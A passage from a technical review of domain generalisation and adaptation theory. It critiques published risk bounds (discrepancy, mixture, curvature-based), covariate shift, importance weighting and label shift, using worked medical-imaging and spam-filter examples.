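where disc(ŝ, t̂) is the discrepancy between the two samples and the complexities take the absolute value of the sum. The estimate needs no labels, because it only compares models with each other. With 10,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.09. All the sampling error here shrinks as the number of examples per domain grows, so a million scans per hospital would help with this bound, whereas they barely affect Theorem 1.

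The joint error makes the bound loose even in easy cases. Suppose the same model is best on both domains, it is wrong on 10% of each, the learner finds it, and the discrepancy is zero. The true target risk is 0.10, but the bound is 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. Mansour and colleagues give an alternative that involves the best source model fₛ* and the best target model fₜ*:

Lₜ(f) ≤ Lₜ(fₜ*) + Dₛ(f, fₛ*) + Dₛ(fₛ*, fₜ*) + disc(s, t).

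In the example this gives exactly 0.10. Neither bound is always smaller, and both contain quantities that require target labels to compute.

Mansour and colleagues also prove a result about regularisation that bears on the linear experiments of Li and colleagues. They consider two models trained by the same kernel method with regularisation strength r, one on the source sample and one on a labelled target sample. If F contains the target's labelling function, and that function also fits the source sample, the two models' losses at any input differ by at most a constant times √(disc(ŝ, t̂)/r). Quadrupling r therefore halves the bound on the harm from training on the source instead of the target. This is another reason to regularise more strongly for unseen domains, but it doesn't determine when r is too large, because a large r may also make the model trained on the target poor.

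In domain adaptation, a learner can also reduce the discrepancy by giving more weight to source examples that resemble the target. But if half of the target patients are older than every patient in the source sample, and F contains threshold classifiers on age, no weighting can bring the discrepancy between the samples below 0.5.

### Unseen domains near the training domains

Domain generalisation provides no target inputs, so the learner cannot compute disc(s, t). *Generalizing to unseen domains via distribution matching* (Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues, 2019) relates the unseen domain to the convex hull of the training domains, which is the set of all their mixtures. It starts from the lemma that if every two training domains lie within a distance ε of each other, then so do every two mixtures. This holds because, on any event, the difference between two mixtures is a weighted average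 of differences between training domains, and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

For an unseen domain u, let π₁, …, πₙ be the weights of the nearest mixture and γ the distance from u to it. Their theorem is that

Lᵤ(f) ≤ Σⱼ πⱼLⱼ(f) + γ + ε + (the difference between the labelling rules).

Under covariate shift the last term disappears, and if u is itself a mixture then γ is zero as well.

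The term ε is unnecessary. A mixture of the training domains is itself a domain, and its risk is exactly Σⱼ πⱼLⱼ(f). Using this mixture as the source in the two-domain bound gives

Lᵤ(f) ≤ Σⱼ πⱼLⱼ(f) + γ + λ,

with γ measured by the discrepancy and λ the joint error of the mixture and u. Take again the model with risk 0.10 at hospital A and 0.20 at hospital B. At a new clinic that draws 30% of its cases from A's population and 70% from B's, its risk is 0.17 by simple averaging. If A and B have very different scanners, ε can be close to 2, its maximum under Albuquerque and colleagues' definition, and their bound is then vacuous.

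Their theorem also lacks a joint-error term, which makes it false as stated. Suppose the class F contains only one model, which calls every patient healthy. All training patients are healthy, while every patient at the new hospital has a disease that is visible on the scan. The rule from scan to label is the same everywhere, and the distances are all zero because F contains no two models that disagree. The theorem then gives a risk of 0 at the new hospital, where the true risk is 1. Excluding such cases requires either assuming that F contains the true labelling rule or including the joint-error term λ.

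With that correction, here is what a developer can and cannot find out:

| Quantity | What it takes to measure it |
| --- | --- |
| Risks Lⱼ(f) on the training domains | Labelled training data |
| Largest distance ε between training domains | Unlabelled training data |
| Weights πⱼ and distance γ | Unlabelled data from the new domain |
| Joint error λ | Labelled data from the new domain |

Not knowing the weights matters little, because no weighted average of the training risks can exceed the highest one. The other unknowns, γ and λ, are harder to replace. A developer could measure them by treating each training domain in turn as the unseen one, but expecting similar values at a new hospital means assuming a common environment again.

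### Training networks to match domains

Since developers can measure ε and the training risks, Albuquerque and colleagues built a method, G2DM, that lowers both. An encoder turns each image into a list of features, and a classifier predicts the label from them. For every training domain, G2DM also trains a small network to distinguish that domain's features from those of the other domains. It trains the encoder to make these networks less accurate while keeping the classifier accurate.

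The theory doesn't explain why a lower ε should help, given that the bound holds without it. However, the encoder might also bring unseen domains closer to the mixtures, which would lower γ. On PACS, the estimated distances between the unseen domain and the training domains were smaller with G2DM than with ERM in most cases. But an encoder can also make domains match by discarding information that the labels depend on. In the extreme case, it maps every image to the same point, so all distances are zero and classification is impossible. If class proportions differ between domains, even a perfect match reduces accuracy.

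G2DM's accuracy was 73.6% on PACS, against 71.6% for ERM, and 75.9% on VLCS, against 74.9%. Albuquerque and colleagues chose the best model in each run by its accuracy on the unseen domain, which they acknowledge is optimistic. When they used only training domains to decide when to stop, G2DM's accuracy on PACS fell to between 65.6% and 68.8%. They give no ERM figures under these stopping rules.

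A test on brain recordings is more convincing. The task was to classify the emotional state of 15 people from electroencephalography, with each person as a domain. G2DM reached 55.8% against 52.0% for ERM, with the model selected using only data from people other than the one being tested. The covariate-shift assumption probably fails here because brain signals and electrode positions vary from person to person, so G2DM probably improved on ERM even though the theorem's distances miss part of the difference between people.

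*MADG* (Dayal, Cenkeramaddi and colleagues, 2023) includes the joint error and uses a margin loss, which also penalises low-confidence correct answers. Its distance compares the trained model with one other model at a time instead of searching over pairs, so a network can estimate it more easily. The bound keeps ε, which is unnecessary for the same reason as before, and adds Rademacher terms for the sampling error.

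These terms grow quickly with the number of classes k. One of them is 2k²/ρ times the complexity of the model's scores, where ρ is the required margin. OfficeHome has 65 classes, so the factor is 8,450 when ρ = 1. If the scores are linear functions with BX = 2, the usual bound on their complexity puts this term below 1 only if each domain has at least about 286 million images. OfficeHome has about 15,500 images in total.

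As a training method, MADG averaged 66.0% on five DomainBed benchmarks, compared with 65.0% for ERM, with hyperparameters tuned on the test domain. Nearly all of the gain came from OfficeHome, where MADG scored 71.3% and ERM scored 66.4%. MADG did slightly worse than ERM on PACS and 1.4 points worse on DomainNet.

Colored MNIST shows how a small estimate of γ can mislead. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the third. Dayal and colleagues approximated γ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of distance between distributions, and got about 0.05 for each domain. They took this as a sign that the unseen domain lies close to the mixtures of the others. Yet MADG's accuracy on the domain with reversed colours was only 50.5%. (ERM managed 28.7%.)

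That domain is far from the mixtures even when only the inputs are compared. Shape is again 75% reliable in every domain, so a shape-only classifier and a colour-only classifier disagree on 30% or 35% of the images in the two training domains, but on 70% in the reversed one. If F contains both classifiers, the discrepancy from every mixture is at least 0.35. The Jensen–Shannon divergence understates this gap because, for small differences, it grows with their square. Even two domains where colour and shape agree 70% and 30% of the time have a divergence of only 0.08 when compared on that agreement alone. The joint error is also large, at 0.50, because the best common classifier relies on shape and is wrong on a quarter of each domain.

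Adding a training domain enlarges the set of mixtures, so γ can only fall, while ε, the largest distance between any two training domains, can only rise. To reduce ε, developers can learn features that do not vary between domains. To reduce γ, they can augment the training set with artificial new domains. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bridging Domain Invariance and Diversity* that existing risk bounds do not capture the contributions of both strategies at once. They split the feature space into subspaces and analyse each strategy within them to show how the two complement each other. Part of the apparent conflict between the strategies comes from including ε in the bound. In the bound without ε, a more varied training set lowers γ, and there is no penalty for the distance between training domains.

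### Domains as points in a curved space

The same group's other 2026 paper, which extends Rademacher theory under covariate shift, returns to domains drawn at random but adds a distance between them. Wang and colleagues object that earlier theory treats a domain like any other data point, although a domain is a distribution and distributions have their own geometry. In their framework, an encoder maps inputs to a representation space, and each domain becomes a distribution p over that space. They measure the distance between two domains by W₂, the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

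Everything is relative to a reference distribution ν, the average of all domains in the environment. Let ρ(z) be the density of a domain at the point z divided by the density of ν there. The constant C is the largest average of ρ² under ν that any permitted domain can have, and Wang and colleagues define the invariance of the representation as

Inv = 1/√(C − 1).

C − 1 is the largest chi-squared divergence of any domain from ν. It is zero if all domains have the same distribution. If four equally common domains never overlap, each has ρ = 4 on its own quarter of ν and ρ = 0 elsewhere, so C − 1 = 3 and the invariance is about 0.58. An environment with infinitely many domains that never overlap has infinite C, and the theory excludes it.

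The other constant, K, is a lower limit on curvature, defined by Lott and Villani's condition CD(K, ∞). The condition requires that when one distribution moves into another along a shortest path, its entropy relative to ν stays below a straight line between the end values, by a margin that grows with K. K depends on the reference distribution as well as on the shape of the space. A uniform distribution on a sphere of radius R in d-dimensional space satisfies the condition with K = (d − 2)/R², and a normal distribution with standard deviation s satisfies it with K = 1/s², even though the underlying space is flat.

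With n domains and m examples in each, the bound at the end of Wang and colleagues' proof is, with probability at least 1 − 3δ,

Lᴱ(f) − L̂ᴱ(f) ≤ 2R̂_dom + (2q/n) Σⱼ R̂ⱼ(F) + O(√(ln(2/δ)/m)) + O(√((C − 1) ln(2/δ)/(nK))).

**Complexity of the domain risks.** R̂_dom is the complexity of the true domain risks Lⱼ(f). Li and colleagues replaced it with the complexity of losses on single examples, which makes the bound much looser. Wang and colleagues avoid this by keeping R̂_dom, but it cannot be computed exactly and can be estimated only if m is large.

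**Complexity within domains.** R̂ⱼ(F) is the complexity of the model's outputs on the m examples from domain j, and q is the Lipschitz constant of the loss. The average of R̂ⱼ(F) over domains is larger than the pooled complexity in Theorem 1. For the linear class with BX = 2, q = 1 and 100 domains of 1,000 examples each, the upper bound on this term is 0.13, compared with 0.013 for the pooled version.

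To bound the error from sampling examples, the proof applies the single-distribution bound to each of the n domains. Each application can fail with probability δ, but the proof counts δ only once for all n. Applying McDiarmid's inequality once to all mn examples fixes this mistake and improves the term that depends on δ to order √(ln(2/δ)/(mn)).

**Sampling of domains.** A positive curvature K implies that W₂(p, ν) is at most √(2H/K), where H is the entropy of p relative to ν. Since H is at most C − 1, any two domains are at most √(8(C − 1)/K) apart. Wang and colleagues use an earlier result by Redko and co-authors that, if the loss is smooth enough, a model's risk differs between two domains by no more than the distance between them. Replacing one of n domains therefore changes the average risk by at most √(8(C − 1)/K)/n, and the last term follows by McDiarmid's inequality.

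### When the curvature term helps

For losses between 0 and 1, replacing a domain changes the average risk by at most 1/n anyway. With the proof's constant of 6, the new confidence term is √(8(C − 1)/K) times the ordinary one, 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), so it is an improvement only if K exceeds 8(C − 1). For the four domains that never overlap, K would have to exceed 24.

C also gives a bound without using curvature. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the averages of a loss between 0 and 1 on p and ν differ by at most ½√(C − 1), so the risks on two domains differ by at most √(C − 1). This bound is tighter than the curvature version whenever K is below 8. The table gives the largest possible difference in risk between two domains under each bound. K = 3 corresponds to a uniform distribution on the unit sphere in five dimensions.

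| Example | C − 1 | K | Loss range alone | Using C | Using C and K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four domains that never overlap | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.73 | 2.83 |
| Domains with ρ = 1.5 on half of ν and 0.5 on the rest | 0.25 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| The same domains, stronger curvature | 0.25 | 32 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Curvature also depends on the unit of length. Halving every distance in the representation space quadruples K, which by itself would halve the last term of the bound. But the classifier must then be twice as steep to produce the same outputs, and the theorem assumes a fixed limit on how steeply the loss can change. If the developer leaves the classifier's weights free, the two effects cancel. The theorem also requires a convex loss of the form |f(z) − y|^p that satisfies the triangle inequality, which leaves only p = 1, the absolute error, but Wang and colleagues trained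 their networks with cross-entropy.

### The experiments with spheres

To vary the curvature, Wang and colleagues built networks whose representations lie on spheres. The encoder, based on ResNet-18, turns an image into a random point on a unit sphere, multiplies this point by a radius R, and adds the centre of one of several spheres. The network selects the sphere and learns where to put the centres. Wang and colleagues used several spheres because a single small one was hard to train. They tried radii of 5, 2 and 1 on PACS and on Digits-DG, which combines four collections of digit images. On OfficeHome they tried radii of 9, 7 and 5, because smaller spheres had too little room for its 65 classes.

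Wang and colleagues held out each domain in turn and measured the gap between the error on the unseen domain and the error on the training data, averaged over three random seeds. In most cases the gap was smaller for smaller spheres, as the theorem predicts. The exception was PACS with photographs as the unseen domain, where the gap was small at every radius. They suggest that photographs may resemble one of the training domains, but they did not measure this.

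A smaller gap between training and test error doesn't always mean a better model. For example, if shrinking the sphere raises training error from 2% to 10% and test error from 22% to 24%, the gap falls from 20 points to 14 even though the model is worse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that training accuracy varied with the radius, and they describe the gap as supporting evidence rather than decisive validation.

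Shrinking the spheres changes more than their curvature. The centres start at a distance of 3 from the origin whatever the radius, so spheres of radius 5 overlap heavily while most spheres of radius 1 start apart. The PACS network has seven spheres for seven classes. As the radius shrinks, the position on a sphere matters less and the representation comes closer to a record of which sphere the network selected. That leaves less room for all other features, including those that distinguish a sketch from a cartoon. This compression alone could reduce the gap. One could test this by replacing each sphere with a flat patch of the same size. If the gap shrank just as much, curvature would not be the cause.

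A mixture of spheres also probably fails to meet the theorem's condition. The definition requires a connected space in which shortest paths exist, and separate spheres have no path between them. Even if we measured straight-line distances instead, K would not be positive. Suppose ν puts half its probability on each of two spheres separated by a gap a. Moving a small share e of the probability from one sphere to the other gives a squared distance of at least ea², but a relative entropy of only about 2e². A positive K would require ea² ≤ 4e²/K, which fails when e is small enough.

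The network can also partly select several spheres, which places the representation between them. Such points can fill a region of flat space, where K depends entirely on how the data are distributed. If the classes form separate clusters, K is again unlikely to be positive. Either way, the value 1/R² that Wang and colleagues call the curvature is not the K in their theorem. They report neither K nor C for the trained networks, so the experiments cannot show whether the last term of the bound was ever smaller than the ordinary one.

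Wang and colleagues also varied the number of training domains for an ordinary ResNet-18 without spheres. They trained on one, two and three real domains, then reached six with MixStyle, which blends the visual styles of two domains to create an artificial one. The gap usually fell as domains were added, but it fluctuated on PACS when photographs were the unseen domain, and the number of domains mattered less on OfficeHome when clip art was unseen. Almost any theory of domain generalisation, including the bounds without curvature, predicts that more domains help. The blended domains also depend on the three real ones, so they are not new draws from the environment.

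## What the covariate-shift assumption does in the bounds

Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues requires only that domains be drawn independently from ℰ, so it holds whether or not labels depend on inputs in the same way in every domain. It therefore covers customers who disagree about the same newsletter. Covariate shift excludes those customers, so Wang and colleagues are wrong to call it "the most general setting in domain generalization" in their curvature paper, which assumes it.

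The phrase may come from Gouk and colleagues, who also call covariate shift the most general setting. It is the most general of the three they compare, since the other two add restrictions to it. But the proof of their upper bound for ERM never uses a common p(y|x), so it remains valid if each domain has its own labelling rule. The assumption strengthens their lower bound, which shows that hard environments exist even among those where all domains share the same p(y|x). Dropping the assumption only enlarges the set of environments from which a hard one can be chosen.

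Their result for shared support does need it if ρ limits only the ratio of input densities. When two domains p and q have the same rule,

p(x, y) / q(x, y) = p(x) / q(x),

so a limit on how much the inputs differ is also a limit on how much the risk differs. Without a common rule this fails. Two customers who receive identical mail have ρ = 1, yet a filter can be always right for one and always wrong for the other.

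The survey by Wang and colleagues lists covariate shift as an assumption of the bounds for one specific target domain. Those bounds hold without the assumption because they contain a joint error λ, which rises when the labelling rule changes between the source and target domains.

| Bound | Assumes covariate shift? | What the assumption does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blanchard and colleagues, independent domains | No | Nothing |
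| Li and colleagues, Theorem 1 | No | Nothing |
| Gouk and colleagues, upper bound for ERM | Yes | Nothing |
| Gouk and colleagues, shared support | Yes | Turns a limit on input densities into a limit on risks |
| Mansour and colleagues, two domains | No | Can make the terms that need target labels smaller |
| Albuquerque and colleagues, mixtures | No | Removes the term for different labelling rules |
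| Wang and colleagues, curvature | Yes | Lets a distance between inputs limit the difference in risk |

### The extra term in the curvature bound

The curvature proof uses the distance W₂ to compare a model's risk on two domains, which works only if both risks refer to the same labelling function. Suppose instead that domain p has the function fₚ and domain q has f_q. For the absolute error, the triangle inequality gives |h − fₚ| ≤ |h − f_q| + |f_q − fₚ| at every point. Averaging over p and then moving from p to q gives

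𝔼ₚ|h − fₚ| ≤ 𝔼ₚ|h − f_q| + 𝔼ₚ|fₚ − f_q| ≤ 𝔼_q|h − f_q| + W₂(p, q) + 𝔼ₚ|fₚ − f_q|.

The second step changes the domain but keeps f_q, which is the case the original proof covers. The same argument works in the other direction, and with the average over q in place of p. The two risks therefore differ by at most

W₂(p, q) + min{ 𝔼ₚ|fₚ − f_q|, 𝔼_q|fₚ − f_q| }.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) reproduces a 2019 bound by Zhao et al. that has the same extra term but uses a different distance.

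Let Δ be the largest value of this term over all pairs of domains. Replacing one of n domains then changes the average risk by at most (√(8(C − 1)/K) + Δ)/n. The ordinary limit of 1/n still applies, so without the covariate-shift assumption the curvature bound's confidence term is never larger than the ordinary one, but its advantage shrinks as Δ grows. In the most favourable example of the previous section, the geometric part, √(8(C − 1)/K), was 0.25, so the advantage disappears once Δ reaches 0.75.

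### The cost of using one predictor

Covariate shift has a much larger effect on how low the risk can go. For squared loss the effect has an exact formula. Let ηₚ(x) = 𝔼ₚ[y|x] be the average label at x in domain p, which is the best possible prediction for that domain. At each x, the difference y − ηₚ(x) averages to zero, so the cross term vanishes when we expand the square:

Lₚ(f) = 𝔼ₚ[(y − ηₚ(x))²] + 𝔼ₚ[(f(x) − ηₚ(x))²].

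A single predictor f(x) has to serve every domain that can produce x. Let η̄(x) be the average of ηₚ(x) over domains, counting each domain in proportion to how often it produces x. The differences ηₚ(x) − η̄(x) then average to zero at each x, and the same expansion gives

Lᴱ(f) = 𝔼[(y − ηₚ(x))²] + 𝔼[(ηₚ(x) − η̄(x))²] + 𝔼[(f(x) − η̄(x))²],

where the averages now run over random domains as well. The first term is label noise, which remains even with a separate model for each domain. The last term disappears if f equals the pooled average η̄. The middle term, V, is the cost of using one predictor for all domains. It is zero under covariate shift, and no choice of f can reduce it otherwise.

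In the shop where 55% of customers want the newsletter and 45% report it as spam, each customer always labels it the same way, so the noise is zero. The pooled average label, with spam counted as 1, is 0.45, and V = 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.25. Even with unlimited data from unlimited customers, the best common predictor has this squared loss, although a separate rule for each customer would have none.

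No complexity term includes V. A class whose only member is the constant 0.45 has zero Rademacher complexity and zero excess risk, because the loss of the best model in the class also includes V. Theorem 1 remains correct because V is part of the training loss too. A developer can't tell from a training loss of 0.25 whether the labels are noisy or the same inputs are labelled differently across domains. Fitting a separate model to each training domain would help distinguish these cases, given enough labelled examples per domain. In the newsletter case, the separate models would have zero loss.

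V can also be zero for a less useful reason. Suppose every newsletter begins with the customer's name. No message occurs in two domains, so one function of the message can give each customer the right answer, and V is zero. But the function needs a separate answer for every name, and the answers for past customers don't help predict the right answer for the next one. The difficulty then appears in the number of domains a learner must see rather than in V.

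### Inputs that no training domain contains

In the example with names, covariate shift holds only because there is no message on which two domains could disagree. Chen and Xia prove more generally that two domains with no shared inputs always have a common labelling function, because a distribution determines p(y|x) only at inputs it can produce, and p(y|x) can be defined in any way elsewhere. Assuming covariate shift for such domains therefore rules out nothing. The sketches and photographs in PACS come close to having no shared inputs.

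Even when the domains share a meaningful rule, covariate shift does not determine what that rule predicts for inputs missing from the training data. Suppose all training patients are under 60 and a new clinic treats only older ones. Two possible rules could agree for everyone under 60 and give opposite diagnoses above that age. Covariate shift holds under either rule, and both produce the same training data. Whatever a learner predicts for the older patients, its error on them is at least 1/2 under one of the rules. A developer who knows that the rule is linear could eliminate one of them, but linearity is a separate assumption about the rule's shape.

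Chen and Xia respond by defining concept shift differently. They pair the inputs of the two domains by optimal transport, which mostly matches nearby points, and average the distance between the label distributions at the paired points. This average is defined even when the domains share no inputs, and it leads to a bound for any model and loss that do not change too steeply. However, it can be large even when p(y|x) has not changed, because the paired inputs can differ. If y = x everywhere, but the source contains only x = 0 and the target only x = 1, the paired labels differ by 1. Estimating the average also requires labelled target data, so it is a tool for diagnosing a failure afterwards.

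Overlap between the domains is still not enough if the model class does not contain the true regression function. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies the case where some model in the class is within ε of that function at every input. Let C∞ be the largest ratio of test density to training density. The paper shows that ERM can have a squared test error arbitrarily close to C∞ε², even with infinite training data.

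For example, suppose 4% of training patients are over 80, while a new clinic treats only such patients, so C∞ = 25. Model A is off by 0.1 for everyone. Model B is exact for younger patients and off by 0.49 for those over 80:

| Model | Squared training error | Squared error at the new clinic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.0100 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.0096 | 0.24 |

ERM picks model B. The rule is the same at both places, the training data include every kind of patient, and the class contains a model that would have done well.

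### Importance weighting

If the developer knows which patients the new clinic treats, there is a remedy. Importance weighting multiplies each training loss by w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x), the ratio of the input's density in the target domain to its density in the source. Under covariate shift,

Lₜ(f) = ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) pₜ(x) p(y|x) dy dx = ∫∫ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) pₛ(x) p(y|x) dy dx = 𝔼ₛ[ w(x) ℓ(f(x), y) ].

The identity requires the source to produce every input that the target does, since otherwise the ratio has a zero in the denominator. It also requires p(y|x) to cancel, which usually doesn't happen under label shift, and then these weights are wrong. In the example, patients over 80 get weight 25 and everyone else gets 0, so the weighted training errors equal the errors at the new clinic and the developer picks model A.

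Hidetoshi Shimodaira analysed the method in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (Jiao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports his finding that weighting helps when the model is misspecified, while the unweighted fit is more efficient when the model is correct. With a correct model, there is no need to favour one region over another, so the weights only add variance.

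The added variance can be very large. Since the loss is at most 1, the average of N weighted losses has variance at most 𝔼ₛ[w²]/N, where 𝔼ₛ[w²] is the second moment of the weights. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, showed that error bounds for whole classes of models also depend on this second moment. For example, suppose the source is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target is the same distribution shifted by a. Then w(x) = exp(ax − a²/2), and 𝔼ₛ[w²] = exp(a²).

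Weighting also increases the Rademacher complexity. For linear functions, the steps of the random walk in the earlier proof change from xᵢ to wᵢxᵢ, so the bound BX/√N becomes BX√(𝔼ₛ[w²]/N) on average. The table uses 10,000 source examples, and its last column is for bounded inputs with BX = 2 and weights with the same second moments.

| Shift a | Second moment of the weights | Examples ÷ second moment | Limit on the linear class's complexity |
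| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,700 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 55 | 183 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 8,100 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

With a shift of three standard deviations, ten thousand examples are worth about as much as one. The squared shifts of independent features add up, so shifting each of nine features by one standard deviation has the same effect. The source and target distributions overlap everywhere in all these cases, but the source rarely produces the inputs that matter most.

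Developers often cap the weights to reduce the variance, but this underweights the part of the target where the true weights are largest. Every version of the method also needs inputs from the target, so none works for a hospital that has not yet sent any scans.

### When nobody can estimate the weights

Even with unlabeled target inputs, adaptation can require impractically many examples. Ben-David and Urner (2012) proved this in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* for cases where covariate shift holds, the weights are bounded, and a model in the class is perfect on the target.

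The construction has K possible scans, a random half of which show a disease. The source domain produces all K scans equally often, while the target domain produces either only the diseased scans or only the healthy ones. The class contains two models, one that labels every scan diseased and one that labels every scan healthy, so one of them makes no errors on the target, and the learner has to find out which.

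The labelled source sample shows which of its scans are diseased, and the unlabelled target sample shows which scans occur in the target domain. The learner can connect the two only if the same scan appears in both samples. If K is a trillion and each sample has 100,000 scans, the expected number of matches is 0.01, so in about 99% of cases there is no match and the learner can only guess. The theorem shows that, in general, the combined size of the two samples must grow at least in proportion to √K.

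Most of the quantities in the earlier bounds are small here. The discrepancy between the domains is zero because the two models disagree on every scan in both domains. The weights are 0 or 2, with a second moment of only 2, so a learner who knew them would need just a few source examples. The only difficulty is estimating them. Only the joint error λ, which is 1/2, indicates a problem, and measuring it requires target labels.

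With real diseases, similar scans usually have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner also analyse labelling rules that change smoothly with the input. The required number of examples then grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates, so learning from images is unlikely to be practical unless a few features contain most of the information.

### Covariate shift after encoding

Modern networks classify a learned representation z of the input x, so it matters that p(y|z) can differ between domains even when p(y|x) does not. Suppose a full scan always distinguishes a tumour from an old scar, but an encoder reduces both to "shadow on the lung". The probability of a tumour given a particular full scan is either 0 or 1, and it is the same at a cancer centre as at a screening clinic. But if 90% of patients with shadows have tumours at the centre and 20% do at the clinic, the probability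 of a tumour given only the shadow differs between them.

In general, p(y|z) is an average of p(y|x) over all the inputs that the encoder merges into z, and each domain weights those inputs by its own frequencies. The average is guaranteed to be the same in every domain only if the merged inputs all have the same p(y|x). Statisticians call such a representation sufficient. The representation in the shadow example is not sufficient, and V rises from zero to about 0.12 for patients with shadows if the two hospitals have equal weight.

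This is a problem for the curvature bound, because Wang and colleagues assume a common labelling function on the representation space, which covariate shift in the raw scans does not guarantee. Merging inputs also makes domains look more alike, which improves their invariance measure. For patients with shadows at the two hospitals, an encoder that merges tumours and scars instead of keeping them apart lowers C − 1 from about 0.49 to zero. It also raises the extra term |fₚ − f_q| from 0 to 0.7, but the published bound omits that term.

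Merging can also create a common rule where there was none, for example if an encoder for Colored MNIST keeps only the digit's shape.

Jiao and colleagues use sufficient representations to make importance weighting practical. Their method learns a representation from labelled source data, trains a classifier to distinguish source from target in that representation, and converts the classifier's output into weights. It then fits the final predictor to the weighted source data. The weights correct for the difference that remains between the two domains after encoding, so the method does not require the encoded domains to look the same, unlike methods that match domains.

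Weighting in the smaller space reduces the variance because the weight of a representation is the average of the weights of the source inputs that share it. If nine independent features each move by one standard deviation but only one affects the label, keeping only that feature lowers the second moment of the weights from about 8,100 to 2.7.

The weights also become easier to estimate. Jiao and colleagues' bound on the excess risk is of order n^(−β/(2β+p)) for p input coordinates and smoothness β, and it improves to n^(−β/(2β+d)) for a representation with d coordinates, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of labelled source examples used to train the predictor, and the number of examples used to estimate the weights grows with n. With β = 2 and p = 100, halving the first bound takes about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ times as much data. With β = 2 and d = 5, halving the second takes about 23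 times as much.

These rates assume that the learned representation is sufficient and that the density ratios are bounded. In experiments on six synthetic and real datasets, the full method had the highest average accuracy among four variants designed to separate the effects of encoding and weighting. This result supports combining the two steps, but it doesn't show how often a network learns a sufficient representation.

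Training on the source labels may do little to stop an encoder from merging scars with tumours. If 99% of the shadows at the training hospital are tumours, merging the two lowers accuracy on patients with shadows there by only one percentage point. At the screening clinic, the resulting classifier would label every shadow a tumour and mislabel 80% of them. Jiao and colleagues include terms for lost information and mismatched labels in their general bound, but the weighting step can't correct these errors, because after the merging all patients with shadows have the same representation and so get the same weight.

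## What happens when class proportions change

Under label shift, the class proportions p(y) change while p(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a patient is ill from a single blood test result, x. Within each class, x is normally distributed with variance 1. Its mean is +1 for ill patients (y = +1) and −1 for healthy patients (y = −1). Ill patients make up 90% of the source domain and 10% of the target domain.

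If a fraction π of patients are ill, Bayes' rule gives

ln [ p(+1|x) / p(−1|x) ] = 2x + ln(π/(1 − π)).

The best classifier labels a patient as ill when x is above −½ ln(π/(1 − π)), which is −1.10 for the source domain. It misses 1.8% of ill patients and wrongly flags 53.9% of healthy ones, but only a tenth of source patients are healthy, so the overall error is 7.0%. In the target domain nine tenths are healthy, and the same classifier is wrong on 48.7% of patients. A threshold of +1.10 would reduce the target error to 7.0%. More source data would not help, because the classifier is already the best possible one for the source.

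### Weighting by inputs and weighting by labels

Importance weighting by pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) assumes covariate shift, so the weighted loss is the error the classifier would have on the target's inputs if the source's p(y|x) still held. At every x, predicting the label more likely in the source still gives the lower weighted loss, so the best threshold stays at −1.10. The weighted loss also underestimates the target error, giving 20% when the true error is 49%.

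If covariate shift did hold, 20% would be correct, and 57% of target patients would be ill instead of 10%. Unlabelled target data cannot show which assumption is right, because the distribution of x is the same in both cases.

Under label shift, p(x|y) cancels from the ratio of the joint distributions:

pₜ(x, y) / pₛ(x, y) = pₜ(y) / pₛ(y).

The correct weight therefore depends only on the label. Healthy patients get weight 9 and ill patients 1/9, which moves the best threshold to +1.10. The second moment of these weights is 8.1, so 10,000 source examples have an effective sample size of about 1,200.

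### Causes and effects

The inputs alone don't show which of the two assumptions holds, so the choice has to rest on knowledge of how the data arise. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) base it on the direction of causation. They assume that the mechanism p(effect|cause) contains no information about the distribution of causes, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other.

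When x is the cause, the mechanism is p(y|x), and a change in p(x) is covariate shift. Their example is predicting how cells splice genetic transcripts from the genomic sequence. The splicing machinery may be much the same in two species whose sequences have different statistics. When x is the effect, the mechanism is p(x|y), and a change in p(y) is label shift. A person who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, so reading handwritten digits means predicting a cause from its effect. If one region's postcodes contain more 7s, people there may still write a 7 the same way. The blood test also predicts a cause from its effect, because the disease raises x.

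The assumption implies that extra unlabelled inputs should not help in learning p(y|x) if x is the cause, but may help if x is the effect. Schölkopf and colleagues compared this prediction with results from three earlier studies of learning from partly labelled data, and the results supported it, according to *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022). The evidence is indirect because those studies did not involve a change of domain.

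Knowing the causal direction is not always enough to tell whether covariate shift holds, because how patients reach a hospital also matters. Suppose a specialist clinic admits only people whose blood test came out above zero. The disease still causes the test result, but the clinic selects on the test result x alone, so p(y|x) stays the same and covariate shift holds. Both p(y) and p(x|y) differ from their values in the general population. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that selection can change both, and they also assume that cause and effect have no hidden common cause.

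### What happens when features match across domains

Many methods for domain adaptation train an encoder to give source and target features the same distribution, following the bounds that contain a distance between domains. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved that this raises the error when class proportions differ. Their lower bound uses the Jensen–Shannon distance d, the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two classes, any encoder and any classifier f on top of it,

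Lₛ(f) + Lₜ(f) ≥ ½ [ d(Yₛ, Yₜ) − d(Zₛ, Zₜ) ]²,

provided the difference in brackets is not negative. Here Yₛ and Yₜ stand for the class proportions in the two domains and Zₛ and Zₜ for the distributions of the features.

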